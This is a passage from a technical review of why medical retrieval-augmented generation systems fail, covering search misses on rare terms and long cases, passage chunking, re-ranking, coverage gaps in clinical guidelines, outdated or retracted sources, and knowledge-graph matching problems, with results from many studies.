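| More specific term | 64.4 | 76.9 |
| Abbreviation | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Implied | 52.8 | 67.6 |

Training helped most with abbreviations, where the gap is largely one of vocabulary. Implied matches also improved but still scored lowest. Li (2026) found in *MedHEB* that models good at matching text with text were less reliable at connecting different kinds of scan or linking a phrase to one region of an image.

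*Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare* (Apawti, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared nearly 200 factual questions with nearly 200 patient cases, using the guidelines of the Dutch College of General Practitioners as the library for both. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and a language model checked the results for ten types of error, which could overlap. Missed retrieval affected 19 factual questions (10%) and 61 patient cases (31%). It was the most common error in the patient cases, followed by fabricated content, which affected 58.

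One of the misses concerned a 67-year-old man with flu-like symptoms who had become breathless and confused. The question was what to tell him about contacting the practice again. The system retrieved five passages on the causes of influenza, its usual course and when to suspect it, but none listed the warning signs that should make a patient call back.

These counts are rough. The judge recorded a miss whenever the passages contained less than 80% of the claims in the reference answer, so one missing claim out of four was enough. The project lasted about ten weeks, which left little time for checking by hand. Some case questions also asked for an opinion that the guidelines never state, which would inflate the clinical total. But the same judge applied the same threshold to both sets, so labelling alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

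### Rare names

An embedding model learns a term's meaning from examples of its use, and rare disease names have few examples. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of this scarcity in clinical text. SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary for coding diagnoses and findings. The researchers masked a coded concept in a note and had software suggest it from the surrounding text. A keyword method included the right concept in its top ten suggestions 43.9% of the time when more than ten past notes contained it, 16.6% when three to ten did, and 7.7% when only one or two did. In that last group, the right concept typically ranked about 990th. An embedding-style method did worse in all three groups. This task differs from finding passages, and a concept can be scarce in one hospital's notes without the disease being rare.

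Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for terms that embedding models consistently miss. They took random entities from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and used encyclopaedia text about a related entity as the query. The retriever had to place the right entity in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever, a widely used embedding model, did so about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random selection. An encyclopaedia paragraph is a harder query than a real question, so the 11% figure matters less than the differences between entities. Some were retrieved reliably and others almost never, and the researchers could largely predict which from the embedding alone.

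A hospital could therefore check a list of rare diseases before launching a system, without waiting for searches to fail. To address the problem, the researchers added explanatory text about the hard-to-find entities to the passages that mention them, which raised nDCG@10 by an average of 4.5 points on three general benchmarks. They did not test this on disease names.

Some evidence suggests that matching a patient's findings directly to disease profiles works better for the rarest diseases. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested a retriever that compares a patient's coded findings with curated profiles of 8,553 diseases and genetic conditions. For ultra-rare diseases, it ranked the correct one first in 25.6% of cases, while none of eight small language models without a library to search exceeded 4.6%. But this method needs both a curated profile of the disease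 and coded patient findings, and most RAG systems don't have both.

### Long cases and cut passages

Embedding search works less well on long case descriptions. Suppose that a case contains n unrelated findings and that the embedding gives them equal weight. Its cosine similarity with a passage about only one of them is then 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three findings and 0.33 for nine. Real embeddings don't follow this formula exactly, but they show the same trend. Each extra finding weakens the match with passages about the one that matters, and passages on the general theme of the case rank higher.

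Documents blur in the same way, which is one reason to cut them into passages. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the cutting matters in *When Cases Get Rare*, using 639 questions about cases that fall outside standard guidelines. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from published case reports. Another model then changed details such as the patient's age, swapped in synonyms and added irrelevant conditions. Physicians kept only the realistic questions. For each question, the retriever had to find the source report among 53,617 reports averaging 2,730 tokens.

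BGE-large, the best of the 15 retrievers the researchers tried, ranked the right report first for 35.2% of questions when they embedded only the first 512 tokens of each report and question. This rose to 62.9% when they split the reports into overlapping 512-token passages and scored each report by its best passage. Splitting the questions as well added only 1.4 points, since most already fit within the limit.

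Retrieval worked best when a new passage started every 128 tokens, so that most of the text appeared in four passages. The right report then came first 64.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% when passages did not overlap. This overlap makes the index roughly three times as large, because an average report becomes about 19 passages instead of 6. Doubling the passage length to 1,024 tokens lowered the score of another retriever, BMRetriever, from 60.6% to 48.2%.

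Overlap between passages helps less when a guideline gives a recommendation in one paragraph and its exception several paragraphs later. The exception may say only that the advice does not apply to patients with poor kidney function. If it names neither the drug nor the disease, it scores badly on both keywords and meaning. The search then returns the recommendation without the exception, and the model has no sign that anything is missing. In Apawti's analysis, passage boundaries had separated related facts in 29 clinical questions, compared with 3 factual ones.

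It may be better not to split short documents into passages. Zhang, Phan and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, tested a system on 109 questions that patients or carers might ask, using a heart-failure education website as the library. On the questions it could answer directly, the system's answers contained 75% of the words in the reference answer when the model received whole web pages and 63% when it received extracted snippets. A 150-page guideline is too long to give the model whole.

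### Which components help

Several retrievers appear in both the off-guideline test and *R2MED*, which allows a rough comparison. The first two columns show how often the right case report ranked first or in the top five.

| Retriever | Right report first | Right report in first five | *R2MED* average (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 56.0% | 72.6% | 15.1 |
| MedCPT (trained on PubMed searches) | 20.8% | 41.2% | 9.0 |
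| Contriever (general) | 38.5% | 53.2% | 11.8 |
| BMRetriever-410M (biomedical) | 60.6% | 76.5% | 18.1 |
| BGE-large (general) | 64.3% | 82.9% | 17.0 |

BM25 did better than 12 of the 14 embedding models on the case reports, even though the questions had been reworded to make keyword matching harder. Medical training did not guarantee good results, and MedCPT came last of the five on both tests. The case-report figures are probably higher than any of them would achieve in practice, because each question began as a copy of a report in the library, and a doctor's new patient may not resemble any published case.

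The methods ranked differently in the heart-failure study. For directly answerable questions, BM25 returned the right page in its first seven results 69% of the time, and MedCPT did 94% of the time. The study used MedCPT's cross-encoder, which reads the question and the page together. Models of this kind are normally used for re-ranking, but a single website is small enough to search this way. BioBERT, a biomedical language model not trained to match questions with documents, returned the right page in its first three results only 9% of the time. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from the same pages, so the scores may be too high for every method.

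Re-ranking search results from a large library can help a weak retriever but harm a strong one. Lee and colleagues used MedCPT's cross-encoder to reorder the top 100 reports. For a weak retriever, this raised the share of questions with the right report in the first ten from 41% to about 66%. It barely changed the results for BGE-large, and a general-purpose re-ranker cut BGE-large's share from 87.5% to about 54%. On *R2MED*, too, three re-rankers helped weak retrievers, and none improved the strongest. A re-ranker trained on ordinary web questions may rank reports for a clinical case less accurately than a good first search does. Adding one without testing it on clinical questions could make the system worse.

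Fusing keyword and embedding search has better support, although the evidence is limited. A company compared twelve pipelines on 250 case vignettes of rare or ambiguous presentations. On average, 55% of the first five documents were relevant with keyword search, 62% with embeddings and 68% with the two fused. A pipeline that also had a re-ranker reached 69%, but its retriever had been tuned on the same 250 cases. The data are under a non-disclosure agreement, so nobody can repeat the test. In *CliniQ*, fusion beat the best single embedding model mainly on exact-wording matches and did slightly worse on most other kinds.

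Better search does not always produce better answers. BGE-large ranked the right case report first 8 percentage points more often than BM25 did, yet GPT-5.2 answered 76.8% of questions correctly with BGE-large's top report and 77.0% with BM25's. MedGemma, a weaker medical model from Google, scored 4 points higher with BGE-large. Kim and colleagues and Nourbakhsh and colleagues saw similar results when they swapped retrievers on exam questions. All of these comparisons involve reasonably good retrievers, though, and a poor one would probably lower accuracy more.

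### Why not retrieve more?

A larger k can retrieve the right passage when it ranks eighth or twentieth, but it also makes the input longer. In the off-guideline test, BGE-large had the right report in its first 100 results for 96.4% of questions. However, 100 average reports come to about 273,000 tokens, more than many models can take in, and 99 of them describe other patients. Taghavi and colleagues note that long inputs can also dilute a model's focus and lower the quality of its answers.

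Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off by giving models one, three or five of BGE-large's top reports. The last row shows the results when the model received only the correct report.

| Reports given to the model | Right report included | GPT-5.2 correct | MedGemma correct | OpenBioLLM correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.0% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 64.3% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 81.1% | 64.0% | 47.6% |
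| 5 | 82.9% | 82.2% | 59.8% | not tested |
| Correct report only | 100% | 89.8% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Retrieving five reports instead of one made the right report available for another 19% of questions. GPT-5.2 gained 5 points from this, while MedGemma lost almost 4. With reports retrieved by BM25, MedGemma fell from 62.0% with three reports to 50.7% with five. OpenBioLLM's drop is easier to explain, since it can take in only about 8,000 tokens and three average reports exceed that.

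The best number of passages to retrieve (k) therefore depends on the model, the library and the type of question. A value that suits a strong model with a large context window can be harmful for a small one that a hospital runs on its own computers. Each question tested had a single source report, so one good hit was enough, but it would not be enough for an answer that combines several facts.

### Searching more than once

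Sometimes a single search is not enough at any value of k, because the words needed for the next search appear only in its results. In one simple case from Apawti's analysis, a 46-year-old woman had bruised her wrist and wanted to know which painkiller to take. Four of the five retrieved passages contained the same sentence, which recommended paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory gel and referred the doctor to a separate guideline on pain. The fifth was about resting the hand. None gave a dose, so the model supplied one from its training. The dose was correct, but the clinician had no source to check it against. A second search, for the pain guideline, might have found a source for the dose.

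*SEARCH-R* (2026) describes the general approach, in which a model writes sub-questions as it goes and runs a search for each. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes a medical version called i-MedRAG. The model asks a follow-up question, an ordinary RAG pipeline answers it, and the model uses all the answers so far to write the next question. A clinician can read this chain of questions and answers afterwards, which is an advantage over one opaque search. But a missed step can break the chain. If an answer needs three linked searches and each succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only about half the time, unless the model notices a failure and tries again.

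So far, letting a model search while it reasons has produced small measured gains. Zhang, Li and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B draft an answer to use as the query, and the average score on *R2MED* was 36.8. Letting the model run its own searches as it reasoned raised this to 38.2, while switching to a stronger model, o3-mini, with no extra searches gave 41.4. On these queries, a better first guess at the answer improved retrieval more than further searching did, and it was also faster.

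In the off-guideline test, agents that searched repeatedly did much worse than a model given the results of a single search. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 51.8% of questions correctly without retrieval and 77.8% when given three reports from one search. The deep-research version of the same model, which plans and runs many searches, scored 53.5% with access to the same reports and the web. DR Tulu, an open research agent, scored 19.9%.

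The marking may explain some of this. An answer counted as wrong if it mentioned the right procedure without making it the main recommendation, and agents built to write long reports are likely to list several options. The agents were also general-purpose, and ones trained for diagnosis may do better. Still, a doctor deciding the next step for a patient needs one recommendation, so a report that only lists the right procedure among several does not answer the question.

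## What clinical guidelines and medical literature leave out

The painkiller dose given for the woman with the bruised wrist had no source because the retrieved passages referred her doctor to a separate guideline on pain. If the library contained that guideline, the search failed. Otherwise, the system had a coverage gap that no search could have overcome. A missing edge is the equivalent of a coverage gap in a knowledge graph. Both problems can produce the same answer, but a better retriever or a reworded query would only help with a search failure. Filling a coverage gap requires adding a document.

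Automatic scores rarely show which problem occurred. *Re:CAP* (2026), a paper on auditing the search step in company systems, notes that popular tools check whether an answer agrees with the retrieved passages and whether those passages are relevant. An answer can pass both checks and still omit something the search never returned. Counting such omissions would require labeling the relevant documents for every query, but a production index can hold 100 million passages or more and change continuously.

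### Telling a gap from a failed search

The most direct way to test whether the library lacks a fact or the search missed it is to look for the fact by hand, trying synonyms, abbreviations and disease codes. If the fact turns up, the search failed. Not finding it is weaker evidence that it is missing, because the person may also have used the wrong words, and nobody can read millions of passages.

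To check whether a system's sources contain a fact, a person should search the indexed text, not the original documents. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, found that some wrong answers came from tables that became unreadable when software extracted the text from guideline PDFs. A doctor could find the fact in the PDF, but the retriever had no usable copy of it.

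Another test, often called an oracle condition, is to give the model the correct passage directly. If the answer is now right and the passage was already in the library, the search was at fault. If the answer is still wrong, the model failed to use the evidence. Vollmer and colleagues ran this test on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with their oral cancer questions. On a five-point accuracy scale, it scored 4.08 without retrieval, 4.44 with retrieval and 4.96 with the correct guideline section.

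Missed passages explain at most about 0.32 of the last gain of 0.52. The search missed the relevant text about 8% of the time, which would be four of the 50 questions, and each miss could have lowered a question's score by at most four points. The rest of the gain probably came from removing the irrelevant passages, so an oracle test tends to overstate what a better search would achieve.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, ran a larger test. Their library was 354 US entries from BMJ Best Practice, a reference for clinicians with one entry per topic. They generated 3,200 patient scenarios from these entries, so the library always contained the answer and every miss was a search failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five entries by title. Its choices included the right one for 97.3% of treatment scenarios,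 where the disease was usually known, but for only 56.1% of scenarios that asked for a differential diagnosis. When the model was given a condensed excerpt of the correct entry, 96.2% of its answers followed the guidance, compared with 83.1% without retrieval.

A developer can also remove part of the library and run the same questions again, as researchers have done with a diagnostic agent for rare diseases. If accuracy drops, the answers depended on the removed documents. If it doesn't, either the model could already answer without those documents or the search wasn't retrieving them. This test measures what the library's sources contribute, but it can't identify sources the library lacks.

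The first two tests can be combined:

| Is the fact in the indexed text? | Is the answer right when the model receives the correct passage? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The search |
| Yes | No | The model's use of evidence |
| No | Yes, using a passage from elsewhere | Coverage gap |
| No | No | Coverage gap, and adding the document will not be enough |

### Diseases without a guideline

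There may be no guideline for an ultra-rare disease. Orphanet, an international database of rare diseases, began collecting guidelines in 2012. Pavan, Rommel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Rare Diseases*, reported that by July 2015 Orphanet had published 277, which covered 1,122 entries in a database of more than 7,800 diseases and disease groups. The share covered was below 14%, because the 1,122 include subtypes and the 7,800 do not. Only 2% of the guidelines were for diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in a million.

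The collection has grown since 2015, but the reasons for its gaps still matter to anyone building a library. Orphanet had published only about half of the suitable guidelines it found, because it could not get permission from the copyright holders of the rest. It also preferred guidelines that covered a whole disease, so it would normally exclude one that dealt only with surgery for the skeletal problems of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue.

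Published case reports can fill some of these gaps. Lee and colleagues interviewed ten US physicians, who said that surgeons, internists and oncologists often turn to case reports when guidelines don't cover a case, while specialists in emergency medicine and infectious diseases rarely do. Lee and colleagues' library of reports was large, but it contained only open-access articles from journals known to publish case reports. Case reports are also much weaker evidence than guidelines, since a patient who recovers after a treatment may have recovered for other reasons.

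### Patients whom guidelines leave out

Even an excellent guideline for a common disease may not apply to patients with several illnesses, because the clinical trials it is based on often exclude them. For example, if a drug's trials excluded people with advanced kidney disease, the guideline may give a standard dose but no advice for patients whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. A retriever would return the standard dose as a close match to the query, even though it may be wrong for the patient.

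*Canadian guidelines for clinical practice* examined 16 guidelines for chronic diseases from 2004 to 2009. Fifteen made specific recommendations for patients with one additional condition, three for patients with two, and one for patients with more than two. All 16 discussed side effects, but only ten discussed drug interactions related to the additional conditions. Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion in their systematic analysis, *Current Guidelines Have Limited Applicability to Patients with Comorbid Conditions*.

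Cynthia Boyd and colleagues (2005) applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, she would have had to take 12 medications in 19 doses a day and manage seven tasks herself, while her doctor would have had 18 more. Some of the advice conflicted. Anti-inflammatory painkillers for her arthritis could raise her blood pressure, and hydrochlorothiazide for her blood pressure could raise her blood sugar. Only the diabetes guideline discussed how to manage patients with other chronic conditions.

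A RAG system that ran one search for each of her five diseases could retrieve five correct passages and cite each accurately, but the passages would not cover how the five recommendations affect one another. Adding a drug interaction database would help with pairs of drugs, but it would not show the doctor which of the 12 drugs to leave out.

Guideline writers can't cover multimorbidity by writing a document for each combination of conditions. Fifteen common chronic conditions can form 105 pairs, 455 sets of three and 3,003 sets of five. *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, a report by guideline developers who have worked on the problem for ten years, describes the difficulty as finding useful recommendations without getting lost in thousands of combinations. Several guidelines now address multimorbidity itself, and a retrieval library for older patients should include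 them.

For now, the model has to do the combining, with mixed results. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models plan treatment for patients with several chronic conditions. Some models added unnecessary drugs, which created new conflicts with the patient's other drugs or conditions. Several agents discussing the case as a hospital team would did no better than a single agent.

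### Outdated and retracted sources

An outdated library contains old facts in place of current ones. Korean obesity guidelines, for example, changed between 2018 and 2024 as new drugs became available, so a library with only the 2018 edition may return a treatment that the current edition no longer recommends.

Bergamaschi and colleagues measured how quickly a clinical reference goes out of date by comparing the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of the US entries in BMJ Best Practice. Over those nine months, the publisher revised 283 of the 354 topics and made substantive clinical changes to 140, about 40% of the total. Software identified the changes, so the exact share is uncertain, but a hospital that copied the reference and updated its copy every few years would fall far behind.

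The researchers then wrote 630 scenarios whose answers depended on the changes and tested seven Gemini models. Without any guideline, the models followed the current advice in 70.9% of scenarios on average. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised entry raised it by 15.0. When given the old entry, every model scored well below its result without a guideline. An outdated library can be worse than none, at least on questions where the advice has changed.

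These results come from Google researchers testing Google models, and the grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was one of the seven models tested. It gave the same rating as physicians on 178 of 200 treatment plans, so it seems adequate for differences this large.

A doctor reviewing a decision from 2018 needs to know what the guideline recommended then, so deleting old editions isn't a complete solution. Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy on superseded guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. Search tools raised accuracy by up to 14 points on old guidelines, a gain measured for GPT-5, and by at most 5.6 points on current ones. A library that keeps every edition needs a date on each passage and a filter that uses it, or old and new advice can reach the model in the same prompt.

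Retracted papers are harder to manage because their text looks the same as it did before retraction. A library copied from PubMed before a retraction will keep returning the paper as ordinary evidence, and developers can't rely on the model to identify it as retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles from a range of fields and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly said no 82% to 88% of the time, and when they did identify a retraction, their reasons were often wrong. They wrongly flagged at most 55 of 34,070 valid articles. The models had no internet access, so the test measured only what they had learned in training. The practical remedy is to check the library regularly against retraction notices, but a review article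 that relied on a retracted paper may still remain.

### Languages and local rules

Only 32% of the 277 guidelines that Orphanet had published by 2015 were in English, so an English-only library would have missed about two thirds of them. Twenty-five diseases had guidelines in both English and French, and only six had guidelines in English, French and German. Orphanet's preference for the single most comprehensive document partly explains the small overlap, but a doctor in France and one in Germany would still have had quite different libraries if each searched only in their own language.

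Research on medical RAG does little to address this gap. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong et al., 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that most used embedding models trained mainly on English text. Of the 229 studies that described their data source, 80% used only public data. Hospital protocols like the São Paulo antibiotic guide are usually private, so the literature contains little evidence on the documents a hospital would most need to add. Only six studies concerned low-resource settings.

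Guidance also differs between countries that share a language. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios on which the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice disagreed. When given no guideline, the models followed US advice about 69% of the time and international advice about 58% of the time. Some answers to international scenarios used British terms, such as NHS pathways and a 999 ambulance call, but applied diagnostic or treatment criteria typical of the US. A British doctor could easily mistake such an answer for local advice.

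Supplying the correct edition raised the international figure to 77% and the US figure to 82%, while the wrong edition sharply lowered both. The remaining errors occurred even with the right document in the prompt, so gaps in coverage did not cause them. The researchers attribute these errors partly to the difficulty of finding the rule that applies to a given patient in a full-length entry.

### What neither the library nor the model knows

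The effect of a coverage gap depends on whether the model knows the missing fact from training.

| | Model knows the fact | Model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Library contains it** | Retrieval adds little to accuracy but gives the clinician a source to check | Retrieval helps most, if the search succeeds |
| **Library lacks it** | The model could supply the fact, but retrieval may make it less likely to | The answer omits the fact or contains an invented one |

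Harm is most likely in the bottom right cell. The retriever always returns its k best matches, even if they are about a neighbouring disease, so the clinician still sees an answer with real citations. In the bottom left cell, the model could fill the gap itself, and some developers try to encourage this. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) describes a method in which a model summarises the retrieved documents, lists what is missing and writes background text to fill the gaps. This is reasonable if the model has learned the missing facts. If it hasn't, the method still has it write about them, and the software may have no way to distinguish the two situations.

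*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how large the bottom right cell may be. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list the main clinical features and causal genes of all 10,892 conditions in Orphanet. They scored each list of features against a curated one by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. If the curated list has 15 features and the model names ten, two of them correct, the score is 2 out of 23, or 0.09. The median score was below 0.10 for all six models. The models did better on genes, where Claude recalled a median of 64% of the known ones and GPT-4o 61%.

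This measure understates the models' knowledge because it counts a slightly broader term as a miss. A measure that gives credit for related terms put the median similarity at about 0.55 for the two commercial models and 0.40 for the open ones. A program that ranks diagnoses did as well using Claude's lists as it did using Orphanet's. Newer models would probably also do better than these did.

Libraries have large gaps too. Orphanet lists clinical features for only 4,281 of its 10,892 entries, or 39%. OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases, could fill many of the gaps, since 6,715 Orphanet entries have a matching OMIM record and nearly all OMIM diseases have listed features. That would leave at most roughly 4,200 entries without features in either source. The number of uncovered diseases is probably smaller, because some diseases without a curated list may still have case reports and many Orphanet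 entries must be groups or subtypes. *An Additional Criterion to Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation II* puts the number of known rare diseases at only six to seven thousand.

Gaps in the library and gaps in the model also tend to coincide. Groza and colleagues found that the models' lists matched the curated ones better for diseases recorded in both databases than for diseases recorded only in Orphanet. Suppose that a library and a model each lack 40% of the facts needed. If the gaps were unrelated, 16% of the facts would be missing from both, and if they coincided completely, 40% would be. The figure for a real system lies somewhere in between and is hard to estimate, but it is probably higher than it would be if the gaps were unrelated.

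Within Orphanet, the researchers found no meaningful correlation between how common a disease is and how well the models described it, but guidelines were scarcest for the rarest diseases. The library may therefore be a weaker source than the model for ultra-rare conditions, even though the model has little information about them.

A model's unsupported additions are sometimes right. The researchers reviewed 130 features that the commercial models had listed in organ systems missing from Orphanet's description of the disease. Published case reports supported 42% of them, OMIM already listed 27%, and 31% were invalid. A curator with time to check the literature could use such a list, but the error rate is too high for use in a clinic.

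### Two tests on German guidelines

The gains from retrieval are clearest when the library contains a fact that the model often lacks. Two German studies tested this situation.

Vach and colleagues split two national guidelines, on carotid artery narrowing and acute stroke, into 770 passages. Two radiologists, one a specialist in neuroradiology, wrote 85 questions, and the software gave four models the same five passages for each question. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o-mini, the only model also tested without retrieval, answered 20.0% of questions correctly without it and 57.6% with it, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. Its remaining answers were inaccurate but unlikely to cause harm. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 70.6% correct and 10.6% wrong.

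The four models gave 50 wrong answers with retrieval. One researcher attributed 40 of them (80%) to the search, eight to the model's reasoning and two to unclear questions. In some of the search errors, the passages mixed up carotid artery surgery with stenting, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside. Because all four models received the same passages, one bad search could produce four wrong answers, so the 40 errors may come from as few as 11 questions. The 80% is therefore a poor measure of how often searches fail, but it does show that these models usually answered correctly when the passages were good.

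Vollmer and colleagues compared five models with and without the oral cancer guideline. They asked 50 questions across 17 topics. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged content-level hallucination, meaning any claim that was fabricated or contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Hallucination without retrieval | Hallucination with retrieval |
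|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |
| All five | – | – | 42% | 4% |

Accuracy rose substantially for the three weaker models, while the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant. Hallucination fell steeply in all five. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, however, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, the same as Mistral, and GPT-5's gain of 0.64 was significant. Weaker models may have gained more partly because a model that already scores above 4 has little room to improve on the scale. In a small test of 20 questions on a second guideline, about a form of jaw necrosis linked to bone-protecting drugs, hallucination fell from 40% to 4%.

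Three surgeons also rated the answers. The researchers removed the citations to hide which answers had used the guideline, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their ratings may reflect what they expected of retrieval. The automated judge did not know which answers had used retrieval, but the researchers had checked it against the same surgeons. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because in an earlier round the surgeons had flagged hallucination in only 1.3% to 10.0% of answers from the four open models without retrieval. The drop from 42% to 4% is more trustworthy than either number alone, because the same judge applied the same definition to both sets of answers.

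### Questions written from the library

In both German studies, the questions were written to fit the guidelines, which sets knowledge coverage (c) in the earlier formula to 1 or very close to it. For example, with invented values of r = 0.92, u = 0.95 and m = 0.40, the needed fact would appear in 92% of answers on such a test. If the library covered only half of the facts needed for real patients, the same system's figure would be 66%, a drop that the test results could not have predicted.

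The separate search test by Vach and colleagues is an extreme case because every question had an answer in the library by design. A language model read each of 384 guideline passages and wrote a question that the passage could answer. Keyword search returned the source passage in its first five results 82.0% of the time, and four embedding models did so between 34.1% and 78.4% of the time. The questions probably borrowed words from their passages, which would favour keyword search. Bergamaschi and colleagues also generated their scenarios from the library, but made some of them atypical or borderline.

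Taking the reference answers from the guideline also means that the test treats the guideline as correct even where it is out of date. The oral cancer guideline dates from March 2021. If a model recommended a treatment that came into use later, the judge could mark the answer as less accurate, or even as a hallucination, for contradicting the reference. Retrieval would then look better than it is, because it steers the model towards the old advice.

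To measure gaps in the library, a developer has to collect questions from clinicians or patients who have not seen it, then search it by hand for each fact needed to answer them. Kim and colleagues used real patient questions, which meet the first condition. The retriever found no relevant passage for a quarter of them, but without a hand search nobody knows how many of those had an answer in the library.

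## How medical knowledge graphs are searched and where they fail

Searching a medical knowledge graph takes more steps than searching text. The software matches the terms in a case to entities, follows edges outward from them, and then has to trim the results before writing them into the prompt. Each step can lose the fact needed for the case.

*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked whether an 83-year-old woman in intensive care had a contraindication to the antibiotic vancomycin. Her record did not name a kidney problem, but her level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, showed severe kidney impairment. PrimeKG, a large public medical graph, lists kidney disease as a contraindication to vancomycin. The model gave "yes" a probability below 3% when it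 had only her laboratory values or only the PrimeKG link, and 65% when it had both.

Even the correct answer is incomplete, because the edge records the contraindication but not how to manage it. Doctors do give vancomycin to patients with poor kidney function, but they adjust the dose and use blood tests to check the drug level.

### What the graphs contain

Medical graph searches rely heavily on four resources.

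| Resource | What it holds | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) | Terms from many medical vocabularies, with one identifier for all terms that mean the same thing | Matching a doctor's wording to a standard concept |
| Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) | Standard names for abnormal findings, arranged from general to specific, with links to diseases | Describing a patient's symptoms and signs |
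| Orphanet | Rare diseases, with their features, genes and frequency | Finding candidate diagnoses |
| PrimeKG | Diseases, symptoms, drugs and proteins, joined by edges such as indication, contraindication and side effect | Following links between a patient's conditions and drugs |

The copy of PrimeKG that Du and colleagues used has 17,080 disease entities, 15,311 symptoms and other effects, and 7,957 drugs. Gaps in a graph's sources carry over into the graph. Most Orphanet entries list no clinical features, so a disease that comes only from Orphanet may have no symptom edges, in which case a search that starts from the patient's symptoms can't reach it directly.

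Developers also build graphs from text by having a language model read guidelines or papers and extract triples, each with two entities and the relation between them, such as "doxycycline treats ehrlichiosis". On one medical dataset in *MemGraphRAG* (2026), graph systems retrieved more of the relevant evidence than plain text search did, but they also retrieved more irrelevant material, and their answers were less accurate. One cause is that the model reads each passage separately, so it can store the same disease under several names in unconnected parts of the graph.

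### Matching the case to the graph

Software that read only diagnosis codes would have missed the kidney impairment of the woman on vancomycin. Du and colleagues looked for similar cases among 28,582 intensive care stays. In 29.9% of the stays, laboratory results showed an organ problem missing from the codes while the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. Many of these prescriptions were probably reasonable, so the figure is not a rate of medical errors, but it shows how often diagnosis codes omit a relevant finding.

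The software then has to find the right entity in the graph. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026), a model wrote its own queries to PrimeKG. When it made up the entity names, none of its queries returned anything. After the researchers gave it examples of which way the edges run and added a step that matched its terms to real entities, 82% of queries returned results. Some of those results may have been irrelevant.

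Standard codes help, but many have no exact equivalent in the graph. When Du and colleagues used UMLS to match about 10,200 diagnosis codes, only 4,168 had one. Most of the others needed a synonym or a broader parent concept. The parent concept is often good enough for a common disease, but a rare subtype may need different treatment from its parent. For prescriptions, the matches covered 91.1% of the volume but only 47.9% of the distinct names, so the unmatched names were mostly uncommon.

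A wrong match is harder to notice than a missing one. Du and colleagues found 21 codes that mean different things in the 9th and 10th editions of the International Classification of Diseases. E8341, for example, is a transport accident in one edition and excess magnesium in the blood in the other.

A correctly matched concept may also be disconnected from the main part of the graph. The same researchers built a second graph from the records of 1,000 people in an Alzheimer's disease study. Improved matching raised the share of brain-imaging data linked to the graph from 35.8% to 88.4%, but all 80 imaging concepts were still disconnected, with no path to any disease, drug or symptom. A developer who checked only the matching rate would have missed this problem. The researchers fixed most of it by linking the scan findings to 22 HPO terms.

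### Following the edges

Once the software has its starting entities, it can collect their direct neighbours or follow longer paths. Each edge along a path is called a hop. A drug's side effects are one hop away, while a disease connected to the drug through a shared protein is two hops away. The number of candidates grows quickly with distance. If every entity had 40 edges, a search from one entity would find up to 40 entities at one hop, 1,600 at two and 64,000 at three.

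Du and colleagues measured the effect of distance by asking a model 500 yes-or-no questions about whether two entities were connected. The model answered without the graph, with a fixed set of edges, or by querying the graph one step at a time. Guessing would score 50%.

| Connection | Hops | No graph | Fixed set of edges | Model queries the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
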